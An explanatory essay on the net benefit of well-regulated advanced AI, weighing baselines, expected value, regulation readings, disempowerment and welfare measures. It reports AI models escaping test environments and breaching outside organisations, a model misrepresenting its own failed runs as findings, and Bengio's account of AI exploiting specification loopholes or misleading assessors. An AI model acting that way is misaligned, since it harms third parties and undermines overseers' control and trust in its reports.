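# Would well-regulated advanced AI make the world better off, and by how much?

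## What the question asks

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work at or above human level, including systems far beyond that level. Some of the best-known researchers who warn about its dangers also think it could do a great deal of good if governments regulate it well enough. The claim that well-regulated advanced AI would make the world better off is about its net effect, meaning all its benefits minus all its harms, compared with some world in which things went differently. The claim is conditional, so a person can accept it and still doubt that any government will regulate AI well enough. Accepting it also commits a person only to a positive net effect, which could be slight, like that of an ordinary new technology, or larger than anything in history.

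In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes his claim about AI's benefits conditional on solving two problems. The control problem is how to make AI behave as its developers intend and not turn against people. The coordination problem is political, and concerns how to stop any person, company or government from abusing the power of AI and how to prevent a loss of control anywhere on the planet. If humanity solves both, Bengio writes, "there is a good chance that humanity could benefit immensely", in health, the environment and most people's economic prospects.

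That is a strong condition. Bengio points out that a perfectly coordinated world would not need to solve the control problem, because it could decline to run any experiment with a real risk of producing uncontrolled AI. A world that could refuse the dangerous projects would probably gain more than it lost from the rest. So under his condition it is fairly easy to believe that AI would make the world better off, and most of the controversy is over the word "immensely". He does not think the world is close to meeting the condition. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered in September 2026, he described AI agents that had escaped containment and, against instructions, launched cyberattacks. He asked for licences, liability insurance and proof of safety before training and deployment, and he was still confident that people can build AI that stays under human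 control.

People who agree that AI would make the world better off can differ a thousandfold on how much. The AI researcher Stuart Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, asked what would follow if machines could do everything humans can do, at much lower cost and much greater scale. Such machines could raise everyone on Earth to a respectable standard of living, which Russell equates with a roughly tenfold increase in world GDP. The future income, discounted to today, would be worth about 14 quadrillion dollars. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. He estimated that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Russell's gain of 900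 percent is more than a thousand times as large. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and Acemoglu used evidence about existing tools, while Russell was considering machines that nobody had yet built.

In late 2026 the best systems reach the level Russell imagined in some kinds of work and miss it in others. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes a task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and relays Ethan Mollick's description of the model as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This unevenness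 shows in office work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria, which still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces had a person submitted it. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the cap on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that newer versions had not closed the gap, but Epoch has already handed over part of one job,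 making basic charts.

### The four choices

Russell and Acemoglu differ partly because they disagree about what AI will do, and partly because of choices each had to make before calculating anything. Anyone who estimates the net effect has chosen a baseline, a time horizon and whose welfare to count, and has assumed something about regulation, often without saying so.

The gain from AI depends on the baseline, which is the world we compare the AI outcome with. Suppose a society earns 100 a year and would keep earning 100 without AI, and suppose advanced AI doubles that at once. Over fifty years the society earns 10,000 with AI and 5,000 without it, a gain of 5,000. If the alternative is instead the same AI arriving ten years later, the society earns 100 a year for ten years and 200 a year for forty, or 9,000 in total. The gain from having AI now is then only 1,000.

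Much of the policy debate concerns delay, so the smaller figure is often the relevant one. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban, seem to want superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) eventually, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom adds that every available baseline carries risk, since without superintelligence 170,000 people would still die every day and other dangerous technologies would continue to develop. The flat line at 100 in the example leaves out these deaths and risks.

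Getting a good thing sooner can even be a loss. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what happens if all progress moves forward by one year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, say because the sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain a year at the final quality, which could be much higher. But if progress itself causes the end, for instance through a weapon that someone is bound to invent, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year without gaining anything. Ord does not say which case is ours. His argument concerns all progress at once, so it applies only loosely to speeding up AI alone, but it shows that "sooner is better" depends on an assumption about what will end humanity.

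One can also compare regulated AI with unregulated AI, which measures how much the rules help. If unregulated AI would be a disaster, good rules might make the outcome much better and still leave people worse off than if nobody had built the technology.

The choice of whose welfare to count matters even among people now alive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, models three paths for the US economy to 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that GDP ends up 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, depending on the path. On the fastest path, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent. Someone looking at total output would describe that economy very differently from someone looking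 at the people out of work. There is also the choice of whether to count people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, while an impersonal view also counts possible future people, whose numbers could be vast.

Time horizons vary just as much. Korinek and his co-authors stop at 2030 and Acemoglu after ten years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Imas (2026) consider only the next 10 to 15 years and set aside 2080 and 2100. A discount rate has a similar effect to a shorter horizon because it gives later years less weight. Bostrom supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400, which is 35 times as much life if every year counts equally. With a constant yearly risk of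 death and a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, which is less than twice as much.

Of the four assumptions, the one about regulation is usually the least explicit. Estimates of the economic gain usually leave out the danger. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, which compares an economy of autonomous AI agents with one that keeps AI as a tool, assumes that people have already solved the problems of safety and alignment. Anthropic's scenarios omit policy responses and possible catastrophic risks, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports. They also calculate output from the supply side alone, without accounting for whether people who have lost their wages could buy what the economy produces. Such figures are estimates of gross benefits rather than net effects.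 The opposite mistake is to define "sufficient" regulation as whatever removes every serious harm, which makes the claim that regulated AI would be good nearly true by definition.

### Expected gain

Nobody knows which outcome will occur, so a single figure for the net effect has to combine the possible outcomes. The usual figure is the expected gain, which is the sum of each outcome's net effect multiplied by its probability. The example below uses invented probabilities and gives gains as percentages of present income.

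| Outcome | Probability | Net effect | Probability × net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary new technology | 70% | +5 | +3.5 |
| Major economic change | 20% | +30 | +6 |
| Tenfold income | 9% | +900 | +81 |
| Catastrophe | 1% | −100 | −1 |
| Expected gain | | | +89.5 |

The most likely outcome is a gain of 5, but the expected gain is nearly 90, almost all of which comes from a branch with a probability of 9 percent. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still give opposite answers to "will AI make much difference?", because one reports the most likely outcome and the other the expected gain. Acemoglu estimates the most likely outcome. His estimate does not refute someone who thinks a tenfold gain is unlikely but possible, unless he also shows that the chance is tiny.

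The same pattern appears in real models, in a milder form. The RAND researchers ran their model many times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). On average, autonomous agents added 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth beyond what AI tools alone would add. The median was 2.6 points, with half the runs above it and half below. The average is higher because a minority of runs had very fast growth.

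The worst outcome in the table can also largely determine the expected gain. A score of −100 treats a catastrophe as the loss of one year's income, which is far too mild if the catastrophe kills everyone. If the score is −10,000 instead, at the same probability of 1 percent, the expected gain falls from +89.5 to −9.5. Bengio reasons this way about lifespans. He argues that quickly doubling life expectancy is not worth much as a bet if it comes with a risk that everyone dies, and he would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later. How large the negative number should be depends on how welfare is measured and whether future people count, and economic data can't settle either question.

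### Growth rates and levels

Economists state some predictions about AI as a level (how much richer people will be by a given date) and others as a growth rate. Growth compounds, so rates that look small lead to large levels over time. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting size.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
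| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Growth in advanced economies is now around 2 percent a year. Moll and Imas collect some of the much higher forecasts that circulate among AI insiders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times its present size after ten years. Moll and Imas advise first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. They suspect most people would arrive at much lower rates that way, since even doubling income in 15 years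 takes only 4.7 percent a year. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and call even that massive.

In Anthropic's fastest scenario, GDP is 32 percent larger by 2030, which means about 7 extra percentage points of growth a year if the gain builds up evenly over four years. In the slowest scenario, GDP is 1.6 percent larger, which means less than half a point a year.

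A growth forecast normally describes the whole economy, including the growth that would have happened without AI. If income grows 4.7 percent a year with AI, it doubles in 15 years. Without AI, it would have grown 2 percent a year, or about 35 percent in total, so AI makes the economy about 48 percent larger. If income grows 16.6 percent a year with AI, it rises tenfold in 15 years, which is about 7.4 times what it would have been without AI.

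## What "sufficiently regulated" could mean

Bengio has stated his condition in two ways. One is an outcome, that the control and coordination problems are solved. The other is a set of requirements that a legislature can write into law, the licences, insurance and proof of safety he asked for at the UN. A country could impose all of those requirements and still lose control of an AI system, or impose none and keep control by luck.

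"Sufficient regulation" has at least three readings. On the outcome reading, regulation is sufficient if no catastrophe happens. Nobody can guarantee that, so in practice the standard is a tiny probability of catastrophe. Bengio says the acceptable probability of human extinction is "infinitesimal". On the procedural reading, regulation is sufficient if developers meet specified duties, such as testing models before release, holding a licence, admitting outside auditors and paying for damage. On the optimum reading, regulation is sufficient once any further rule would do more harm than good.

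Il Foglio's *Everyone wants to control AI. But nobody really knows how* (2026) describes the trade-off behind the optimum reading. Overly weak rules may take effect only after a few firms dominate the market and the harm has occurred, while overly rigid rules may hold back what is useful. The table below uses invented numbers, including a loss of 10,000 from a catastrophe.

| Rules | Expected benefit | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Net effect |
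|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5% | 500 | −400 |
| Light | 90 | 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Strict | 60 | 0.2% | 20 | +40 |
| Very strict | 20 | 0.1% | 10 | +10 |
| Ban | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Moving from light to strict rules reduces benefits by 30 and expected losses by 80, so it is worth doing. Moving from strict to very strict rules reduces benefits by 40 and expected losses by only 10. Strict rules are therefore the best option, although they leave a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, which Bengio would be unlikely to call infinitesimal. The answer also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss were 100,000 instead, strict rules would have a net effect of −140 and very strict rules −80, and the ban would be the best option.

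### Is the claim true by definition?

On the outcome reading, "well-regulated" means that nothing goes badly wrong. Saying that well-regulated AI would be good then says little more than that AI will be good if it isn't bad, because this reading assumes away the danger that people mostly argue about. Without the catastrophe, the expected gain in the earlier table of possible outcomes is +90.5, however likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is.

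But the claim can fail even on the outcome reading, because rules can prevent a catastrophe in ways that also prevent the benefits. Regulating asbestos well enough that it harms nobody more or less means that nobody uses it, and the world then gains nothing from asbestos. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) say that a good system for governing superintelligence should use the technology's potential as well as avoid destruction, and that progress should come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. A small example of the conflict came in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds. Such an order may prevent harm, but users lose the models while it lasts. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that the European Commission then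 had to assess the practical consequences for European users.

The claim can also fail on the outcome reading because harms short of catastrophe, such as mass unemployment, could outweigh the benefits.

The optimum reading has a subtler problem of the same kind. If regulators can ban AI at no cost, the best available rules can't leave the world worse off than it would be without AI. "Optimally regulated AI would do no net harm" is then true by definition when the baseline is a world without AI, although a real ban would cost something to enforce. "Optimally regulated AI would make the world better off" isn't true by definition, because a ban might be the best option, as it is in the table when the loss from a catastrophe is 100,000.

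The claim is plainly empirical only on the procedural reading, which specifies developers' duties and leaves open what happens when they meet them. Catastrophes could happen anyway, and Bengio gives a reason to worry about this. He supposes that an AI has a main goal and an instruction to obey a safety specification written in ordinary language. The two don't conflict if the AI can reach the goal without violating any interpretation of the specification. Otherwise, the AI pursues the goal by searching for an interpretation that permits it, much as a company's lawyers look for a way to make a profit within the letter of the law. Legislators patch the law each time a company finds a loophole, but Bengio doubts that they would get many rounds of patching against an AI smarter than the best legal team.

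Some duties are harder to get around than others. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that testing before release should be only a baseline, and that independent assessors should keep monitoring AI systems in use. A post on financial regulation at the Oxford Law Blogs recommends that regulators treat activities with the same function and risks alike, whatever their legal form. Both proposals would close the loopholes that depend on labels and timing, but neither removes Bengio's difficulty, since a clever enough system could also mislead the assessors.

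### Which harms the condition covers

Most proposed duties target accidents, misuse and loss of control. A tester can check whether a model helps people make a pathogen or tries to escape from its test environment. Concentration of power is harder to test for because it doesn't require a malfunction. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants is also the most useful one to an owner who wants to dominate everyone else. Bengio worries about companies using AI to co-opt their governments, governments using it to oppress their people, and countries using it to dominate other countries.

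Measures against one harm can make another worse. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss inventions that would make it cheap and easy to destroy humanity. One response they consider is to favour paths of development that give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency. That might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also concentrate power to an unprecedented degree.

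Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a harm that could arise even if every developer obeys every safety rule. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately control them, as when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. The larger reason, they suggest, is that these systems have never been able to run without people. Firms need workers, and pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of US GDP. Workers spend their pay, so firms compete to sell them what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can hurt them.

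If AI does the work, all of these reasons weaken together. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to a rentier state, where the government is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens, and it could have an automated police force that never refuses an order.

This can happen without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. A firm that insists on human approval of every decision loses business to a firm that doesn't, and a country that relies on people for defence and administration falls behind its rivals. If the state taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people wouldn't be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Testing models individually might not reveal the problem, because each could be following its instructions correctly.

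GDP could grow quickly in both the mild and severe versions of this future. In the mild version, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In the severe version, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Regulation could slow the process. Kulveit and his colleagues suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more of AI's value a limit gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts such limits alone may also end up weaker than others.

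The main reply is that a few people would take power from the rest, rather than everyone losing it. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages would disappear, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and strong reasons to listen. This argument assumes that developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people intend. The essay roughly estimates that a future where alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

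Much of the dispute is over whether people can stay in charge and still compete. Kulveit and his colleagues think close human oversight makes a firm uncompetitive. The essay answers that an owner can let AI run the whole business without checking anything, compete as hard as anyone, and still collect the profits. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, is not persuaded, and argues in an interview with Wiblin that ordinary competition becomes a race to the bottom even if each person's AI is perfectly aligned with them.

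People also disagree about whether handing over decisions is bad at all. The essay warns that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, because people are selfish and often incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. By that test, a shareholder who never reads the accounts still has power if she can replace the board.

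Another reply is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. But people would respond through elections, strikes and public pressure, which Kulveit and his colleagues expect to stop working. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a stronger version of the reply. He objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. He is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but he also thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

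The critics have a good case against the most extreme version, in which even presidents and chief executives lose control to well-behaved machines. Their case should reassure other people much less, because they lose influence whether it passes to machines or to the people who own them. If "sufficient regulation" covers only accidents, misuse and loss of control, well-regulated AI could still leave most people with more money and much less power, and some of them would not call that better. If it also covers concentrated power, it has to include tax, ownership and constitutional law as well as safety rules, which makes the condition much harder to meet.

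### How likely is good regulation?

Someone could fully accept that well-regulated AI would make the world better off and still oppose building advanced AI, because that decision also depends on how likely good regulation is. Suppose well-regulated AI has a net effect of +90 and badly regulated AI has a net effect of −200. If the two are equally likely, the expected effect is −55. It is positive only if the probability of good regulation is above about 69 percent.

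In his June 2026 Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, the economics commentator Martin Wolf concludes that AI is definitely dangerous, that governments should certainly try to regulate it, and that the attempt will in all probability fail. His main reason is competition. He relies on the historian Niall Ferguson, who sees two arms races, one among a few companies and the other between the United States and China. Ferguson thinks the US government leaves its companies alone largely because of the race with China, so an agreement between the two countries has to come first. Wolf would like them to sign something like a disarmament treaty. The one hopeful sign he sees is public fear of disruption, which may open some room for regulation.

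Developers racing each other have reasons to cut back on what the rules would require. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn list safety research, delays to install and test controls, and control methods that make a system slower or weaker. Wolf notes in a follow-up Financial Times column, *We have to manage the AI revolution*, that even Anthropic has said slowing development would likely be a good thing if it were possible. But Anthropic cannot control its competitors, so he wants rules that apply worldwide, with tests like those for new medicines and with criminal and civil penalties for owners, managers and officials whose AI causes damage.

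Medicines also give good reason to think Wolf may be too gloomy. Bengio cites thalidomide, a drug with horrible side effects, as a case of companies putting other people at risk for profit. Governments responded with stricter testing, and drug companies still compete and make money. The Fortune commentary adds driving, medical practice and critical infrastructure, where governments combine basic qualifications with rules about harm, continuing oversight and investigation of incidents. According to the Oxford post, financial regulation has had some successes as well as its well-known failures. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the choice between acting now with bad rules and waiting until it is too late. Governments get more than one attempt, so they can pass imperfect rules and improve them.

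The record of other industries is good evidence that governments can regulate ordinary AI products, but much weaker evidence that they can regulate a race to build superintelligence. Drug and traffic laws improved because the disasters were limited and legislators could learn from them. The same will probably be true of faulty AI products, fraud and most misuse, but if people lost control of a very capable system, they might not get a second chance. Some AI harms also cross borders. A country can keep an untested medicine out of its pharmacies whatever other countries do, but it can't keep out a pandemic that someone designed with a foreign AI. Bengio adds that laws, agencies and treaties take years or decades to set up, while nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive.

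### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is closest to the procedural reading. Developers must evaluate advanced models and assess the safeguards before placing them on the EU market (European Commission, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026). By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, which Borak (2026) describes as its first regulatory move under the law. The AI Office is small for the job. Before its enforcement powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The EU does not expect to have its own evaluation capacity until 2027.

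In the United States the main new commitments are voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety on 29 September. The Free Press Journal (2026) describes it as "morally binding", with four layers of controls: internal monitoring, independent audits, oversight by company boards and scope for later federal legislation. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Several of these duties would belong in any serious procedural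 standard, but the accord has no penalty for a company that ignores them. Wolf argued in June that the public cannot rely on the self-restraint of AI companies.

Events in the summer of 2026 had already shown why outsiders might want to check. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office's first requests to leading developers covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run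 in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January.

It is unclear whether either company broke the law, because the AI Act exempts research and the models were still being tested when they attacked. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the law reaches that far. If it does not, a developer could meet every duty in the Act while its models break into other organisations' computers. The victims suffer the same damage whether the company calls the work research or a product, which is a good argument for the Oxford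 post's rule that like activities should be treated alike.

On the outcome reading, regulation in 2026 has been sufficient so far, because none of these incidents was a catastrophe. That is weak evidence about the future, since models are becoming more capable and could do more damage by the same route. On the optimum reading, the rules probably fall short. A clear legal duty to contain models during testing would take away very little of the benefit people expect from AI. Tests need realistic conditions, and sealing them off properly takes time and money, but surely little compared with that benefit.

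## What it is for the world to be better off

Weighing AI's benefits against its harms requires a common unit. Most forecasts use GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Other candidates include the value people get from products beyond what they pay, the number of healthy years they live, and how satisfied they say they are with their lives. The choice matters because if everyone's income rises tenfold, GDP rises by 900 percent, but welfare rises by 15 percent under one standard formula.

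### Four measures

GDP counts what people buy at the price they pay for it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that GDP leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for children, and that an accident or an oil spill can increase GDP because somebody pays for the repairs. GDP also leaves out leisure and length of life.

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, estimated how much these omissions matter. They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor or how long she will live. They then ask what share of American consumption would make life in the United States as attractive to her as life in that country. In 2005, French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure, and consumption per person was 60 percent. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535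 hours a year per person compared with 877 for Americans, and had less inequality. With all this included, French welfare was 92 percent of the American level. Across 13 countries, the correlation between GDP and this measure is 0.98, so richer countries are nearly always better places to live, although the median gap between the two measures is about 35 percent.

That correlation is less reassuring for a question about AI, which compares possible futures rather than existing countries. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP can be a poor guide to which of two possible futures would be more prosperous, even if it is a good guide to which of two countries is. Statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth rates of all goods, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose an economy produces only food, and output grows 5 percent a year.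 Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow 1 percent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music, so they are better off. But as they get used to plentiful food, they spend a larger share of their money on music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Trammell thinks general-purpose robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

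A more familiar problem is that many AI products are free or cheap. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value.

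In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million users, that makes $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion the year before. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, entirely because the number of users grew, as the value per user fell slightly. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14 billion on such tools in 2025, so most of the benefit to consumers is missing from GDP, although even $183 billion is well under 1 percent of the US economy.

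Users vary widely around this average. Half of the users in March would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11. A minority value the tools far more, and 12 percent refused even $500, so the true average could be higher. But nobody had to give anything up, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. Each person also answered only about her own access. A student might want a large payment to go without AI while her classmates keep it, but much less if they all stopped together. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that an AI system can create or intensify the wants it then satisfies, in which case people's willingness to pay is poor evidence that it improves their lives.

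Some of the benefit of AI comes as free time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of Korean workers, found that AI reduced the time they spent on their work, but the time saved was almost uncorrelated with extra output. The workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of Americans' web browsing, concludes that ChatGPT makes useful online tasks quicker and frees time for leisure. GDP would not include either gain, and a forecaster who assumed that all the time saved goes into extra production would overstate GDP. The Korean study also warns that workers may gain little if AI takes over the tasks they find fulfilling.

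In healthy life-years, a year in full health counts as one and a year of illness as a fraction, so a drug that gives a patient ten more years at 0.7 adds seven. A year counts the same whether a rich or a poor person lives it, which isn't true of a measure in dollars. But a healthy prisoner scores as well as a healthy free person, and the measure leaves out everything money buys except health. Jones and Klenow use plain life expectancy, which misses illness. A drug that ended chronic pain without prolonging anyone's life would not change their figures. Even so, including life expectancy matters a lot. In seven countries between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, income grew 2.1 percent a year and welfare grew 3.1 percent, and longer lives explain the difference.

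Life satisfaction is usually a person's rating of their life as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 10. In principle it covers anything they care about, including freedom and friendship. But people may get used to improvements or judge themselves against their neighbours, and the scale stops at 10 however good life becomes. It also leaves out how long people live, so a population that dies at 40 and reports an average of 8 scores higher than one that lives to 90 and reports 7.

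### How much welfare extra income buys

An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A utility function turns consumption into welfare, and the most common one is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here *c* is a person's consumption and *u* is her welfare in a year. The number γ (gamma) determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person consumes more. If one person consumes ten times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to the richer person when γ is 1 and a hundredth as much when γ is 2. The name comes from attitudes to gambling, because with this function rich and poor people would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid a gamble over, say, half of it. The constant ū determines how good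 it is to be alive at all.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) sets the utility of death at zero and estimates ū from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Typical estimates value the life of a 40-year-old, who may have 40 years left, at about $10 million, or $250,000 per remaining year. Annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

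If we set US consumption today to 1, a small increase from that level adds the same amount of welfare for every value of γ, and a year of life at today's standard is worth 6. For γ = 2, the formula is u = ū − 1/c, so ū must be 7. Tenfold consumption then raises welfare from 6 to 6.9, or 15 percent, and infinite consumption raises it to 7, or 17 percent. With log utility (γ = 1), the formula is u = 6 + log c, using the natural logarithm, and tenfold consumption adds 2.3, or 38 percent.

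| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 1.25 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +12% | +11% | +8% | +6% |
| 10 times | +38% | +29% | +15% | +8% |
| 100 times | +77% | +46% | +16.5% | +8% |
| Infinite | no limit | +67% | +17% | +8% |

When γ is above 1, extra consumption can add at most 1/(6(γ − 1)) of today's welfare, so an enormous gain in output can be only a moderate gain in welfare. A gain of 15 percent is still substantial, because welfare is measured relative to being dead. It means that someone who lives 80 years at ten times today's consumption has as much lifetime welfare as someone who lives 92 years at today's. Most people would be very glad of twelve extra years, but few would say that they transformed human life.

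Diminishing utility also makes unlikely, spectacular outcomes less important. In the earlier table of invented probabilities, a 9 percent chance of tenfold income accounted for nine-tenths of the expected benefits, measured in income. When the benefits are measured in welfare with γ = 2, it accounts for only half, and the two more ordinary outcomes account for the rest.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on γ, and the evidence on γ conflicts. *The Marginal Utility of Income* estimates values between 1.19 and 1.34 from six sets of happiness surveys, which cover more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. If γ is 1.25, the ceiling is 67 percent above today's welfare, compared with about 17 percent if γ is 2. People's caution about investments suggests that γ is high, while their willingness to save for a future in which they expect to be richer suggests that it is low. Jones prefers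 values above 1, partly because lower ones would justify almost any risk of extinction in return for unlimited consumption.

Longer life doesn't run into the ceiling. If people live twice as long at today's standard, their lifetime welfare doubles, whatever γ is.

### The formula and the poor

The formula gives absurd results for poor people. For γ = 2, welfare is zero when consumption is one-seventh of the American level, or about $5,700 a year. Below that it is negative, which implies that life is worse than death, though people at these incomes generally want to go on living. In Jones and Klenow's data, average income in China, Indonesia, India and Malawi was below one-seventh of the American figure, and Malawi's was only 1.3 percent of it. If consumption was in the same proportion, a year of life in Malawi scores about −70, which is as bad as losing more than eleven years of American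 life. American income per person has risen about eighteenfold since 1870, so a year of life in America then scores −11.

Log utility passes this test, because welfare reaches zero only at about $100 a year. But γ = 1.25 still fails, because welfare reaches zero at about $1,000, roughly twice what the average Malawian consumes on the same assumption. When Jones and Klenow try values of γ above 1, they assume the problem away by adding a constant to everyone's consumption, chosen so that life in Malawi comes out better than death.

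The formula fails at the bottom because Jones fits it at a single point, using the choices of people who consume about $40,000 a year. Those choices contain little information about life at a hundredth of that consumption and just as little about life at a hundred times as much, so the failure at the bottom is also a reason to distrust the ceiling at the top. I would distrust the formula less at tenfold income than in Malawi, though, because the extrapolation is much shorter.

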